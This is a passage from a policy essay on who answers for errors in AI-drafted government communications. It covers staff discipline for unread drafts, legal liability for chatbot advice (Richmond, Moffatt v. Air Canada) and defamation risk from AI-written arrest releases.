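But a rule without any penalty also causes problems. Employees soon learn whether anyone cares about skipped checks, and the conscientious ones spend time on checks that their colleagues don't do. Seattle's watchdog sent the complaint about unlabeled AI use back for a supervisor to handle, as it does when it wants an employee coached. Coaching is about right for a first breach of a vague rule, but too weak for someone who keeps breaking a clear one.

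The penalty for approving a draft unread shouldn't depend much on luck. Two information officers who each do so have done the same thing, even if one draft is correct and the other names an innocent man. An agency that reprimands only the officer whose draft was wrong teaches its staff that skipping the check is fine until something goes wrong. Random audits help because they can find a skipped check before it does harm.

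Leaders should answer for what they say after a mistake. If an agency denies using AI in good faith and the denial proves false, whoever approved the denial should correct it under their own name. A chief who keeps denying AI use after learning the truth has done something worse than the employee who made the original mistake.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose an AI-drafted letter gives a resident 30 days to appeal a $1,200 bill, but the law allows only 14. She appeals on day 20, too late to contest the bill, and disciplining the clerk responsible won't get her money back.

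In the United States, she may well have no claim. The leading federal case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, drew a disability pension that he could lose by earning too much. He asked a Navy personnel office about the limit, followed the outdated rule it gave him, and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorized, so an employee's bad advice can't create a right to a payment that the law forbids.

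Suing a federal agency for negligence instead wouldn't help much. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the US government but excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. States and cities follow their own rules, but many state courts are also reluctant to hold a government to an official's mistake.

In Canada, the airline customer Jake Moffatt had more success in holding a company to account. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy required him to apply before booking, and the airline refused the refund, according to Information Age's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and had linked to the correct policy.

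British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in 2024. According to Pinsent Masons, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this cost him money. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came "from a static page or a chatbot" (quoted in Sookman, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

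Only one of the two cases was against a government. They also come from different countries, and Richmond wanted a benefit that a statute denied him, while Moffatt wanted damages for a careless statement. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but businesses elsewhere are facing similar results. Discussing a German ruling, DLA Piper (2026) sees a possible trend toward holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people.

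A business may also have to honor its chatbot's promise if the business led customers to believe the chatbot could make such promises. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this idea, called apparent authority, to a chatbot that offered a discount it had no power to give. The US government generally isn't bound this way. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government must find out for themselves what its agents are allowed to promise.

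| | Wrong advice from a company | Wrong advice from a US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Can the customer or resident enforce the promise? | Sometimes, through apparent authority | Not for money that a statute denies |
| Can they sue for a careless statement? | Yes in Canada, if they prove the five points | Generally no |
| Who usually bears the loss? | The company, if the claim succeeds | The resident |

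New York City's Kevin Kim argued that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government" when his own agency's chatbot was already making worse ones. A government may not have to pay for such errors, though. If the city fined a shopkeeper for refusing cash on the chatbot's advice, the shopkeeper might do better to use that advice as a defense against the fine than to claim money from the city. The Supreme Court has overturned convictions of people after officials told them their conduct was lawful, but a chatbot may not count as an official.

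No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a public body must pay for its chatbot's bad advice. The question matters more as governments move residents from telephone helplines to chatbots. The United Kingdom launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, partly to reduce calls to government helplines. Testing by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group suggests that the chatbot can point people to the right page but its accuracy may still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

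There is a good reason for the rule in Richmond. Without it, an employee could change the law by misdescribing it, and one faulty chatbot answer could create thousands of valid claims. Agencies that fear such claims might stop giving advice, which would hurt the residents who can't afford a lawyer.

But the rule also weakens the agency's reason to check. Suppose 2 percent of AI-drafted letters contain an error that costs the resident $1,200, and a check that costs $8 in staff time catches 70 percent of these errors. Each check then saves residents an average of $16.80 (0.02 × 0.7 × 1,200). The check is worth doing for the town as a whole, but an agency that bears none of the loss saves $8 by skipping it.

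Agencies can correct much of this themselves. When someone has relied on a wrong official message, the agency should accept the late appeal, waive the penalty or refund the fee where the law allows it. Chatbots should let people save the transcript, because a resident who can't prove what the chatbot told her will have trouble asking for this relief. Where the law forbids such relief, legislators could permit small payments to people who prove they relied on the message, with a cap to protect the budget.

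### Damage to a reputation

An arrest release can harm the person it names, even if that person never relied on it. In Eastbrook's draft, AI wrote that Thomas Harlan "broke into a garage", which nobody had proved. If the department had published the draft unchanged, it would have made that accusation to the public itself.

The defendant in the best-known American defamation case about AI was a developer, not an agency. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the only recipient had seen repeated warnings about errors and decided that the output was false, and that Walters couldn't show recoverable damages. By contrast, a police post presents the claim as fact to thousands of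 people who have reason to believe the police.

The legal standard for publishing such a claim depends on whom it harms. Publishing an unverified AI statement about a private individual could count as negligence, according to The Daily Record (2025), while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. News outlets can often defend themselves by showing that they repeated a reputable wire service, but that defense may not work for AI text because people know the tools make mistakes. In a negligence claim, a record of a proper check would help a department, but Harlan could point to a log showing that nobody opened the sources.

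Agencies sometimes publish false images deliberately, and a correction procedure doesn't help when the agency wanted to give a false impression. The White House posted a digitally altered photo that made the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to weep during her arrest. An official responded to criticism with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. Her lawyer said she had been calm and called the picture "outrageous defamation", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*.

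Nobody appears to have won a defamation case over an AI-assisted police statement yet, and Harlan would face obstacles unrelated to AI. Many states protect officials from suits over statements they make as part of their duties. The federal Constitution wouldn't help him much either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), Kentucky police sent merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man who had been arrested but never convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone didn't violate his constitutional rights and left him to seek a remedy under state law. Harlan's most likely remedy is therefore a prompt correction from the department that named him.
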